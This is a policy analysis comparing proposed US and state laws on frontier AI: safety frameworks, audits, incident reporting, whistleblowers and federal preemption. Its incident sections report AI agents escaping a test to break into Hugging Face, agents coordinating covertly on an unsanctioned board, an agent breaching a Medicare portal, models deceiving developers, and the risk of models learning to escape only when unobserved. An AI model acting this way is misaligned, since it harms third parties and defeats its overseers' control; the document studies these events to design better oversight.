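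Suppose also that the developer could cut the chance of disaster to 0.1% by spending $100 million on better safeguards. The expected loss would fall to $2 billion, so the safeguards would be worth 180 times their cost. The definition would not require them, because it only compares total benefits with total risk, and the model already passes that test. A more useful model could be more dangerous and still pass, even though its customers and investors would get much of the benefit while strangers bore much of the risk.

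Regulators already weigh benefits against risks elsewhere, such as when they approve drugs, and a standard of zero risk would forbid every frontier model. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to measure the chance of a pandemic well enough to tell 1% from 5%. In this example, the model fails if that chance is above 2.5%, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

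The June draft would have required auditors to reach a separate conclusion on each category of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act dropped that requirement, which makes it easier for an auditor to give one overall verdict without explaining how much of the risk came from pathogens and how much from loss of control. The Under Secretary could restore the breakdown through the minimum requirements for assessments, and could also require companies to adopt any safeguard worth much more than it costs, if the courts read the statute broadly.

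### Does publishing a plan change what a company does?

California's SB 53 is the best test so far of a publication requirement, and the result is not very encouraging. Elon Musk often warns that superintelligence could threaten human existence, but his company xAI complies with the law by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones framework", which describes its risk practices briefly and in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way under the law to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors usually do.

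SB 53 may even encourage vagueness, because a large developer can owe a penalty for breaking its own framework. An outsider can catch a developer breaking a promise to delay any model that scores above 60% on a certain virology test, but hardly anyone can catch it breaking a promise to "take appropriate measures". A cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording. The federal texts create the same incentive, since they also require companies to comply with what they publish.

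Federal minimum requirements are a remedy. The Commerce Department could require every framework to name the tests a company uses, the results that would stop a release, and the person who decides. xAI could still set a lenient threshold, but readers would be able to recognize it as lenient.

Disclosure also depends on someone acting on the information. A diner who reads a bad hygiene report can eat elsewhere, but a business that buys an AI model has little reason to switch suppliers over a weak safety framework. It gets most of the benefit of a cheap and capable model and bears only a tiny share of the risk of a pandemic. Insurers, large government customers and legislators have stronger reasons to care, and researchers can at least compare companies' published frameworks.

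The xAI example shows that a disclosure law can have little effect on the least forthcoming company, but it does not show that the law has had no effect overall. Publishing a framework may lead a company to settle questions it had been avoiding, such as who can stop a launch, and the duty to comply makes it harder to quietly abandon those decisions. It is hard to know how often this happens because most large developers already published frameworks before SB 53 took effect.

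In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. They asked for government standards and mandatory independent audits.

### Auditors whose clients pay them

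An audit can test whether a framework describes what a company does, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects that under the Illinois law, auditors would compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The main deterrent to hiring a rubber-stamp auditor would be the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after a disaster.

The FRONTIER Act treats this problem differently for its two upper tiers. Its requirements for the yearly compliance audit closely follow the wording of the Illinois law, including the phrase about demonstrated competence. They also bar the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bar payments that depend on the result. These rules would stop a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. The auditors would need no license, and the Under Secretary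 would have no explicit power to set standards for their work, so Bullock's objection to the Illinois system largely applies to this audit too.

IVOs, which would assess only the largest developers, would face stricter rules. To get a license, they would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, disclose their funding and have the government approve their methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. Under the June draft, an IVO could have lost its license because a client ignored its warnings. The FRONTIER Act would protect an IVO that had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

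Losing its license would be almost the only penalty an IVO faced. Both federal texts make IVOs immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone suffers death or serious injury because of the IVO's willful misconduct. The FRONTIER Act requires the victim to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity might attract auditors to a field where one mistake could bankrupt them, but it also removes the threat of liability, which Bullock called the remaining check on lenient auditing. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the bill and called for verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under this bill, their accountability would depend mostly on how willing the Under Secretary was to revoke licenses.

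There may also be too few auditors at first. Americans for Responsible Innovation observes in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that no independent private market for these checks exists yet. It proposes that the government do the checks at first and hand them to approved private firms if a healthy market develops.

The June draft would have required companies to hire a licensed IVO within a year of enactment, even if CAISI had not licensed any. The FRONTIER Act gives companies a year from the date the first IVO with spare capacity gets its license, which is more realistic but slower. The licensing rules could take 180 days, hiring another year after the first license, and the first report another six months. Even if the government issued a license on the day its rules were ready, the first assessment might arrive two years after the bill became law.

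### What happens after a bad report

The June draft would not clearly require a company to act on an auditor's findings, as Bullock complained. Its list of violations does not include ignoring the auditor's recommendations.

The FRONTIER Act sets out a fuller procedure for the largest developers. Suppose an IVO finds that a company's safeguards against biological misuse are inadequate:

1. The IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot keep the findings to itself.
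2. Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the IVO's opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the IVO thought the danger was an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model for up to 45 days with a provisional order. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence and hand over the information behind the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. This is much closer to due process than the letter that took Fable 5 off the market, although the company normally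 could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it.

But many serious problems are not imminent. A company might have poor safeguards on a model that cannot yet help anyone build a weapon but probably will after its next round of training. The IVO could describe the problem and the Under Secretary could order another assessment, but neither has clear authority to make the company fix it. The company could satisfy the reporting duty by stating that it planned to do very little, and then face whatever public reaction followed a partly redacted report.

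The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action" and could try to interpret that phrase as a power to give orders to developers. But the phrase appears in a list of rules about IVOs, so a court might decide that it applies only to them. Bullock gave a similar warning about the June draft, noting that courts have become skeptical of agencies that claim large powers based on general language.

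### Protection for employees who speak up

Auditors depend on employees to tell them what the documents leave out. Section 113 of the June draft would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees or contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

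Those remedies are generous, but section 113 protects too few reports. If an engineer discovered that a new model gives dangerous help with pathogens, and the company had published every document the law requires, section 113 would not protect the engineer for warning the government, because the company would have broken no law. Bullock called this a serious defect, since legal activity at a frontier developer could easily endanger the public. He also pointed out that state laws already protect employees who report violations. He prefers the approach in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, which also protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security.

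California already protects some employees who report dangers that involve no violation. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a reasonable belief that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

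The FRONTIER Act dropped the whistleblower section. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could still report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department in confidence, but the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee it identified as the source. The sponsors narrowed the June draft to frontier oversight and may have expected whistleblower protection to pass separately. The omission is still odd, because the bill relies so heavily on companies' own accounts of their safety.

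The September coalition letter cited several recent whistleblower accounts as a reason for Congress to act, but did not include whistleblower protection in its minimum conditions for a federal law. It listed that protection among measures that deserve attention.

### The proposals of November 19

On November 19, 2026, Trahan proposed revisions that address the two main weaknesses in the audit system. The government would assign evaluators to companies and could order a company to correct the problems the evaluators found.

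Having the government assign evaluators addresses Bullock's race to the bottom more directly than banning bonuses does. An evaluator that a company cannot hire or replace has much less reason to please it. Some pressure would remain, because people qualified to assess frontier models may hope to work for a frontier developer later. Evaluators could also still depend on the company for access and explanations. The government would have to choose its evaluators well, and a political appointee could assign a harsh one to a company the administration disliked.

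Correction orders would give officials an option between a critical report and an emergency shutdown. Officials could require better safeguards months before a danger became imminent, when the fix would probably be cheaper and the company would not have to withdraw a product. If the revised bill keeps the cost-benefit definition, that definition would become more important, because officials who could order a correction only when a model's risks exceeded its benefits would have to leave many cheap and useful safeguards to the company's discretion.

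On the same day, the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (D-CA) released the outline of the SAFE AI Act, which she is sponsoring with Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT). Because the plan would leave state laws in place, a large developer in California would have to satisfy both SB 53 and the federal rules on safety frameworks. This would add paperwork, but it would also protect the public if the federal rules turned out to be weak.

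Nobody can work out exactly what a bill would require of the $600 million and $400 million developers until the sponsors publish one. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not passed by then expire. Unless lawmakers move very quickly in December, the sponsors of both plans will have to introduce them in the next Congress.

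## Would companies have to report dangerous incidents?

No federal law specifically requires an AI developer to tell the government when a frontier model escapes from a test or when someone steals its weights. California's SB 53 requires incident reports, but in most cases only after someone has died or been injured. The FRONTIER Act would generally require a report within 72 hours, often before any harm has occurred. A less prominent Republican bill would cover more kinds of warning signs.

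When a company reports an incident, officials can warn the next target while an attack is still under way. They can also compare failures across companies, whereas a single developer rarely learns what went wrong at its competitors.

In *Congress moves at tech pace*, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy explains that aviation combines confidential reports from pilots with investigations by a separate body. Pilots who promptly report a near miss are almost never disciplined. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can subpoena evidence. Parshall says the result is about one fatal accident per 100 million commercial flights, though better aircraft presumably contributed too.

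The government tried something similar for cybersecurity in 2022 with the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board produced a useful analysis of a break-in at Microsoft, but it had no subpoena power and no basis in statute. The administration dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating the Salt Typhoon hack of telecom companies.

### What each text requires

The table compares the state laws with three federal texts. One is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, his office argues that the United States has had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with these models.

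| Text | What counts as an incident | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly anonymized summary, starting in 2027 |
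| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as in California | Frontier developers, to state agencies | 72 hours | Individual reports stay with the state |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Unauthorized access to weights; failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures; loss of control | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue, to CAISI | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Individual reports are confidential |
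| Moran's bill | Attempts to evade oversight; theft of weights; dangerous cyber, weapons or AI-research capabilities; some near misses | Developers that the Commerce Department designates, to the Secretary of Commerce | 7 days; faster for imminent or ongoing serious harm | Nothing directly; the Secretary informs ten congressional leaders and committee chairs |
| FRONTIER Act | Unauthorized access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Frontier developers, to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Individual reports are confidential; Congress gets anonymized totals each year from 2028 |

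The White House's March 2026 framework does not include a requirement to report incidents. Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act would require only companies that hold a waiver to report harmful incidents. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the bill mentions a separate report to Congress on how often agencies had waived or modified their rules.

Senator Warner's approach became stricter over the summer. His Secure AI Development Act, announced in July by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), included a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. The bill that Cruz blocked in September would set a reporting deadline of 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent security threat. Thirty days is the longest ordinary deadline in any of these proposals. It may suit a company that wants to investigate first, but it would do little to help another company with the same weakness.

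A short deadline is easier to meet because the first report can be incomplete. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer amend its report, and Moran's bill requires only what the developer knows at the time, with supplements to follow.

The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents to the Under Secretary, "except as provided in" the paragraph on imminent danger. That paragraph sets a 24-hour deadline but mentions only law enforcement. Read literally, the Act would let a developer report its most dangerous incidents to law enforcement without ever telling the Under Secretary, whose office has the AI expertise. The sponsors probably did not intend this and could fix it by requiring both reports.

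### Should a report wait for harm?

California's law requires companies to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a thief copied the weights and a year passed before anyone used them in an attack, the company would not have to report the theft during that year, even though officials can do the most good before the weights are used.

The June draft removed the harm requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. Obernolte and Trahan's text for the U.S. House of Representatives also counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as an incident, with no minimum severity. People often get around chatbots' safeguards. If a model handled a billion requests a day and its safeguards failed on one in a million, the developer might have to file 1,000 reports a day.

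The FRONTIER Act replaced that phrase with harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. That is a very high bar, and it probably goes too far the other way. When Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department took it seriously enough to force the model off the market. The June draft would have required Anthropic to report the bypass. The FRONTIER Act apparently would not, since nobody had gained access to the weights, lost control of the model or suffered catastrophic harm.

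Moran's bill avoids some of these problems by counting dangerous capabilities as well as accidents. A developer would have to report a model that could materially help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure at a scale, speed or sophistication that poses serious risks. The developer would also have to report a model that showed, without prompting, that it could greatly speed up AI research, if the developer reasonably believed this could seriously affect security or public safety.

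The bill also covers near misses, but only if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it. For example, a developer would have to report that its model gave detailed help with a pathogen to someone who turned out to have no laboratory. It would not have to report the incident if its own filter had blocked the answer. This distinction is sensible because it is routine for a safeguard to work, but a company that avoided harm only by luck may not avoid it next time.

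The weak point of Moran's bill is its first category, which covers any behavior suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, circumvent safeguards or get access it should not have. The category has no severity threshold, so a coding agent that tries a blocked command and then looks for another route might qualify, and this could happen many times a day. The Commerce Department could narrow the category through its guidelines, which under the bill should minimize ambiguity and unnecessary burden.

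### Trahan's additions

Trahan's November 19 revisions would bring the FRONTIER Act closer to Moran's approach. Companies would also have to report near misses, models deceiving their developers, and incidents they should have known about. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan promised to release the full bill text later, so the exact wording is still open.

The July version already covers some deception, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company could easily decide that hiding actions from a monitoring system did not meet that risk standard. The addition will therefore matter most if Trahan drops or loosens the standard.

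The "should have known" rule may be the most useful of the three. Under the July version, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that keeps poor logs might never learn enough to have to report. A "should have known" rule would prevent developers from avoiding the duty to report by failing to look for incidents. Regulators would then have to decide how much monitoring to expect of a careful developer, and NIST's October practices on AI agents would be an obvious place to start.

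### Three cases from 2026

California's law was in force when all three cases below occurred. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's was still awaiting signature in early June. The federal texts are proposals. The next table treats all of them as though they had been in force and assumes that the models met each text's threshold. Each date is the latest on which a report could have been due under its column heading's assumption.

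| Text | Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI knew by July 23) | Medicare breach (if OpenAI knew by June 30) | Cryptographic weaknesses (both companies knew by December 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably no report | Probably no report | No report |
| New York and Illinois | Probably no report | Probably no report | No report |
| June draft | August 7 | July 15 | No report |
| Moran's bill | July 30 | July 7 | December 12 |
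| FRONTIER Act | July 26 | July 3 | No incident report |

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Representative Houchin cited this escape when the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI published its account of the incident five days after Hugging Face did, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. If Hugging Face's account gave OpenAI enough information to recognize the incident, the FRONTIER Act's reporting deadline would have passed two days before OpenAI published.

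Whether the FRONTIER Act would have applied depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. Parshall reads it as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and wants Congress to write that into the text. His reading seems natural, and it would be strange if the bill didn't cover the incident its sponsors were citing. Under Warner's bill, OpenAI would have had until August 22 to report, or July 26 if the break-in counted as an imminent security threat.

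OpenAI might have raised another defense under Moran's bill, which excludes behavior that appears only in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The evaluation was designed to test hacking, but presumably not to test whether agents would attack a real company, so the defense looks weak.

California's law probably did not require a report, because there is no indication that the break-in killed or injured anyone. The deception clause might have applied if the agents deliberately evaded OpenAI's monitoring and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but a company's lawyers could argue either way about whether those conditions were met.

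The break-in also prompted a proposal to regulate containment. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, wanted to add containment language to it. Unlike a reporting rule, which helps after an escape, a containment rule could require a developer to isolate its tests properly in the first place.

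In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare health insurance data. The government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

If OpenAI knew about the breach by the end of June, even the 30-day deadline in Warner's bill would have run out by July 30. If it found out later, every deadline would be later too. Under Trahan's "should have known" rule, officials could then ask whether better monitoring would have caught the breach in June.

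But even a report filed on time might not have reached Australia. Under all of these texts, incident reports go to American officials, and the reporting sections of the FRONTIER Act and Moran's bill do not require a developer to notify the victim. The Commerce Department could have passed on a warning, but neither bill would require it to. Data breach laws may require notice in some cases. Still, the owner of a compromised system needs the information more urgently than anyone in Washington, and Congress could add a duty to notify victims in a sentence or two.

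In the cryptography case, which involved no escape or attack, Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when they found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before announcing the findings publicly on December 5 in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

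Only Moran's bill would clearly have required prompt reports, because it covers capabilities that could materially help attackers exploit widely used digital infrastructure. Its seven-day deadline would have started running when each company understood what its model could do, so both reports would probably have been due well before December 12. Under the FRONTIER Act, a dangerous discovery counts as an incident only if something else goes wrong. The companies might have included such a discovery in their summaries of the risks from internal models, but those are normally due only every three months.

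The companies did roughly what a good reporting law would have required. But they had strong reasons to, because their own systems rely on the same kinds of cryptography. They may have more to lose by reporting an embarrassing failure of their own.

### Too many reports, or too few

The usual practical objection to a broad rule is that officials would receive too many trivial reports. That is a serious problem with the June draft's clause on failed safeguards, and perhaps with Moran's clause on evading oversight, but much less of one for actual breakouts and break-ins. Fortune reported that by mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI may have left out others, but a small office could read several times that number.

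Vague definitions can also cause under-reporting, because a company's lawyers will tend to read an unclear term narrowly when a report would embarrass the company. To define "loss of control", Congress could borrow the definition of a control incident from NIST's October practices. That definition would include the Hugging Face break-in but exclude an agent's failed attempt to run a blocked command.

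Parshall also worries about how developers will keep their incident counts down. They could train models not to attempt escapes, which would be excellent, or they could, perhaps unintentionally, train models to attempt escapes only when nobody is likely to notice. Because both would reduce the number of reports, a falling count would be weak evidence that models were getting safer. Reports are therefore worth collecting now, while misbehavior is still fairly easy to see.

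### Secrecy

In the July announcement from the Office of Rep. Trahan, Houchin says the escape is the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the bill, it might well have stayed private. Developers would report in confidence, and the Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress and the president, first due by January 1, 2028, would contain only anonymized, aggregated information. A reader might learn that there had been four losses of control, but not which companies were involved or whether the same one was responsible for all four.

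Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A detailed public report on the cryptographic weaknesses could have helped attackers, and companies will probably be more candid if their competitors cannot read the report. But the case for secrecy is weaker once the problem has been fixed. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts of the July break-in within days. Congress could require a public summary, without technical details, once the immediate danger has passed.

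Confidential reports can also leak. The FRONTIER Act would let any state attorney general opt in to receive incident reports, so a description of how someone stole a model's weights could end up in dozens of offices. But the bill limits access to people with a specific need to know and lets the Under Secretary write rules on secure transmission. It might be safer to send the states a short notice by default and the full report on request.

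### Liability and silence

Companies also worry, reasonably, that their reports will become evidence against them. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

Under Moran's proposal, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, or obtain it through discovery, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. A victim could still sue using evidence gathered elsewhere. Pilots get a similar deal, and it seems fair because it leaves victims no worse off than if the company had said nothing.

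Moran also bars every level of government from using the reported information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, which is harder to justify. Suppose a company reported five escapes in a year, all caused by the same careless test setup. Officials could use the reports to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk, but the company might argue in court that an order to change the setup was forbidden regulation. Congress could protect companies that report honestly from punishment while still letting officials require them to fix the problem.

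The reporting section of the FRONTIER Act contains no such protection and relies on penalties for failing to report. If OpenAI had known of the Medicare breach by June 30 and told no American official until September 1, it would have been 60 days late under that bill and could have owed up to $60 million. Under Moran's bill, which allows penalties of up to $2 million a day, it would have been 56 days late and could have owed up to $112 million.

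Penalties for failing to report an incident work only if someone discovers the failure. The FRONTIER Act gives the public a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents, but a company's failure to report one does not itself count as a critical safety incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

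### Who would investigate?

A report under the FRONTIER Act would have to include the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could ask for more by regulation. Officials would have to review every developer's report but would have no duty to act on it. Parshall also notes that the bill gives them no power to subpoena records or demand documents.

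METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. A developer could satisfy the bill's three basic requirements without reporting either finding, though anyone trying to prevent a repeat would want to know both.

Moran's bill would let the Secretary subpoena witnesses and records, but only to check compliance with the reporting law. That would help catch a company that hid an incident, but it might not let officials investigate why a fully reported incident happened. The AI Incident Database has the same limitation. It has collected about 1,600 cases since 2020, but as far as Parshall can tell, nobody with the power to demand answers has investigated any of them.

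California's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish yearly summaries from January 2027, which will provide the first official figures on how a reporting law works in practice. A count near zero would be hard to interpret, because a company could have had several model escapes and a theft of model weights in 2026 without having to report any of them to the state.

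## What protection is lost if federal law overrides state law?

Overriding state law would remove the only binding duties in the country written for frontier developers. If a frontier developer ignores its published safety framework, California can seek a fine, but no federal AI law applies. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. All three laws also protect people in other states, because a developer is unlikely to train a separate, less carefully tested model for them.

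### Override, exchange or floor

The 2025 moratorium would have removed hardly any existing protection against catastrophe, because no state had a frontier safety law in force when the Senate voted it down that July. The loss would have come later, since California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws after that vote and could not have enforced them under the ten-year version the House had passed. The moratorium offered no federal safety duties in return. Obernolte and Trahan would also have had no California law to copy.

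The Great American AI Act proposed federal duties for developers in exchange for overriding state law for three years. Suspended state laws would stay on the books, so California could resume enforcing SB 53 when the override expired. The FRONTIER Act keeps this exchange but limits the override to three subjects and gives it no end date.

The bill that Senators Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar have been negotiating would also override state AI laws, as Stan reported. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described it as the bill most likely to lead to action in 2026, but found the negotiators divided over how far to go. Because no text had been published, outsiders could not tell how much state law the bill would override.

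The SAFE AI Act outline and Trahan's November 19 revisions to the FRONTIER Act would instead set a federal floor. If federal law gave a developer 72 hours to report an incident and a state gave it 24, the developer would have 24 hours under a floor and 72 under an override.

| Design | Existing state frontier laws | Future state laws | Federal safety duties | Length of the override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
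| Moratorium (2025) | None in force at the time | Blocked | None | Ten years in the House version |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Suspended | Blocked if they "specifically regulate" development | Frameworks, model cards, incident reports, audits | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Overridden on three subjects | Blocked on the same subjects | Much the same, plus a power to stop a model | No end date |
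| Floor (SAFE AI Act outline, Trahan's revisions) | Stay in force | Allowed if at least as strict | Frameworks, incident reports, emergency powers | No override of stricter laws |

### What does "specifically regulating the development" mean?

The reach of the June draft's override depends on its definition of development. The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training goals, training the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The draft exempts generally applicable laws from the override and, in a clause Bullock finds somewhat opaque, "post-deployment activities".

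No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts have no firm precedent for how to read it. Bullock thinks it is narrower than "relating to" but broader than "expressly regulate". A clause that covers state laws "relating to" a subject can override a law that merely refers to that subject. The CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on junk email, overrides state laws that "expressly regulate" commercial email, so a judge can mostly go by a law's wording. For the AI clause, Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice.

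His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and defended the ban as a rule about sales. The Court rejected that defense because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Accepting it would have let any state regulate slaughterhouses by writing its rules as sales bans.

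The same reasoning could invalidate many state AI laws. A state might ban the sale of any model that an outside laboratory had not tested for biological risks before release. The law's text would regulate sales, but a developer could comply only by arranging a test before deployment, which the draft counts as development. The draft would therefore probably preempt the law under Bullock's reading. A law requiring chatbot operators to block requests for nerve-agent recipes would be more likely to survive, because a company could comply by adding a filter to a finished model.

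Bullock concedes that the slaughterhouse clause was broader than the June draft's. A state could argue that the word "specifically" must have some effect, and that Congress would have used broader language if it had wanted to cover sales rules. Bullock's prediction is plausible but far from certain. The uncertainty could itself do damage. The final decision in *Harris* came about three years after California's ban took effect, so a similar lawsuit over the AI clause could last as long as the override. If a judge suspended the state law during the lawsuit, the state would lose most of what it was fighting for even if it eventually won.

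### Which state laws would fall?

Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly override several laws besides the three on frontier safety:

- Texas's 2025 AI law, which bans developing a system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes.
- California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data.
- Colorado's SB 189, which replaced an earlier and stricter law on algorithmic bias.
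- Some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions.

He is less sure about state laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. These laws apply to the companies that operate chatbots, but complying might require someone to change how the model is trained.

A few commentators argued for a much narrower reading, under which federal law would override only the three frontier safety laws and later ones like them. Bullock would have welcomed that one-for-one exchange. He wrote that if the sponsors meant only that, they could win a lot of support by amending the text to make it clear.

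But Trahan's own office read the draft more broadly. Roll Call reported that the office expected the draft to override AB 2013 and part of SB 942, a California law on identifying AI-generated content, and that it described the three frontier laws as being "federalized". DLA Piper also thought the clause could override several laws on developers, including those three. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* instead reported that the draft would not override state laws such as Illinois's SB 315. That is hard to reconcile with the text, because the draft's definition of development includes deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, which is also a central subject of the state laws.

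Most of the other laws on Bullock's list have little to do with catastrophic risk, but each has supporters who would fight a bill that overrode it, and this affects the prospects for frontier safety. Bullock thought it made no political sense for a bill to override child safety laws if it offered frontier safety rules but no child safety rules.

### What the FRONTIER Act would override

Section 9 of the U.S. House bill replaces the disputed phrase with a list. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, or incident reporting. They would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for people and businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchasing. The Texas, Colorado and AB 2013 provisions would probably survive.

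The list also leaves out some important safety rules. A state could apparently still require developers to isolate their models during dangerous tests or build in a way to shut them down, because neither rule is about disclosure, audits or reports. California's protections for employees who warn of catastrophic dangers should survive too, since the override concerns reports by developers, not their staff. That matters because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. Developers could still challenge these state laws in court, because judges sometimes strike down state laws that interfere with a federal scheme even if no preemption clause covers them.

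The FRONTIER Act's requirements are fairly close to the state requirements they would replace, but some companies would have fewer obligations than they do now. For example, California requires a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework. If that developer did not meet the FRONTIER Act's spending test, the Act would not require a framework, and states could not require one either.

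The incident-reporting clause has a similar problem, because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not it is a frontier model. Federal officials would receive reports of only four kinds of serious event, all involving frontier models. A state law requiring a company to report when its chatbot contributed to an adult's suicide might therefore be overridden, even though the federal government would not collect those reports. A court could read the clause more narrowly, since its heading and examples all concern frontier risks. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding the word "frontier".

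The word "new" is ambiguous in a more basic way. If it refers to obligations that a state creates after Congress acts, SB 53 and the other two laws would stay in force, and the bill would only stop states from adding more. If it means any obligation that a state adds to the federal ones, the bill would override the existing laws too. The bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which favors the second reading. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan also supports that reading, since it names the three state laws as the clause's targets. But courts interpret the statute itself, and some judges give little weight to a sponsor's summary, so California would have a reasonable argument for keeping its law.

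States would keep some influence. A state attorney general who had opted in to receive incident reports could sue a developer for breaking the federal disclosure and reporting rules, which would help if the Justice Department had little interest in AI safety. But once the U.S. Attorney General sues over a violation, no state can start its own case on it, and any state case already under way has to wait. A weak federal case could therefore block or delay a stronger state one. And state officials could enforce only the rules that federal officials had written.

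### State laws that nobody has written yet

Bullock thinks losing the laws that states would otherwise have passed in 2027, 2028 and 2029 matters more than losing existing ones. California, New York and Illinois intended their laws as foundations for later efforts. He expects the risks to become harder to deny as models improve, which should let states pass laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026.

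California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 without requiring outside audits. About eight months later, Illinois lawmakers passed a bill that requires them. If Congress had overridden state law between the two, it would have had no state audit requirement to consider when writing a federal law.

This loss may be smaller than it seems. Only fairly modest state bills have passed so far, and without preemption, states might have spent those three years passing more bills like SB 53. A federal regulator could also tighten the rules over time without a new act of Congress, for example at the yearly reviews that the FRONTIER Act requires.

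But an Under Secretary works for a president, who may not want stricter rules. At present, a safety advocate who fails to win them in Washington can turn to states such as California, New York or Illinois. After an override, the only alternative to the administration on those subjects would be Congress, which has yet to pass a frontier safety law. Bullock fears that a decent 2026 framework would stay in place indefinitely while the models kept improving.

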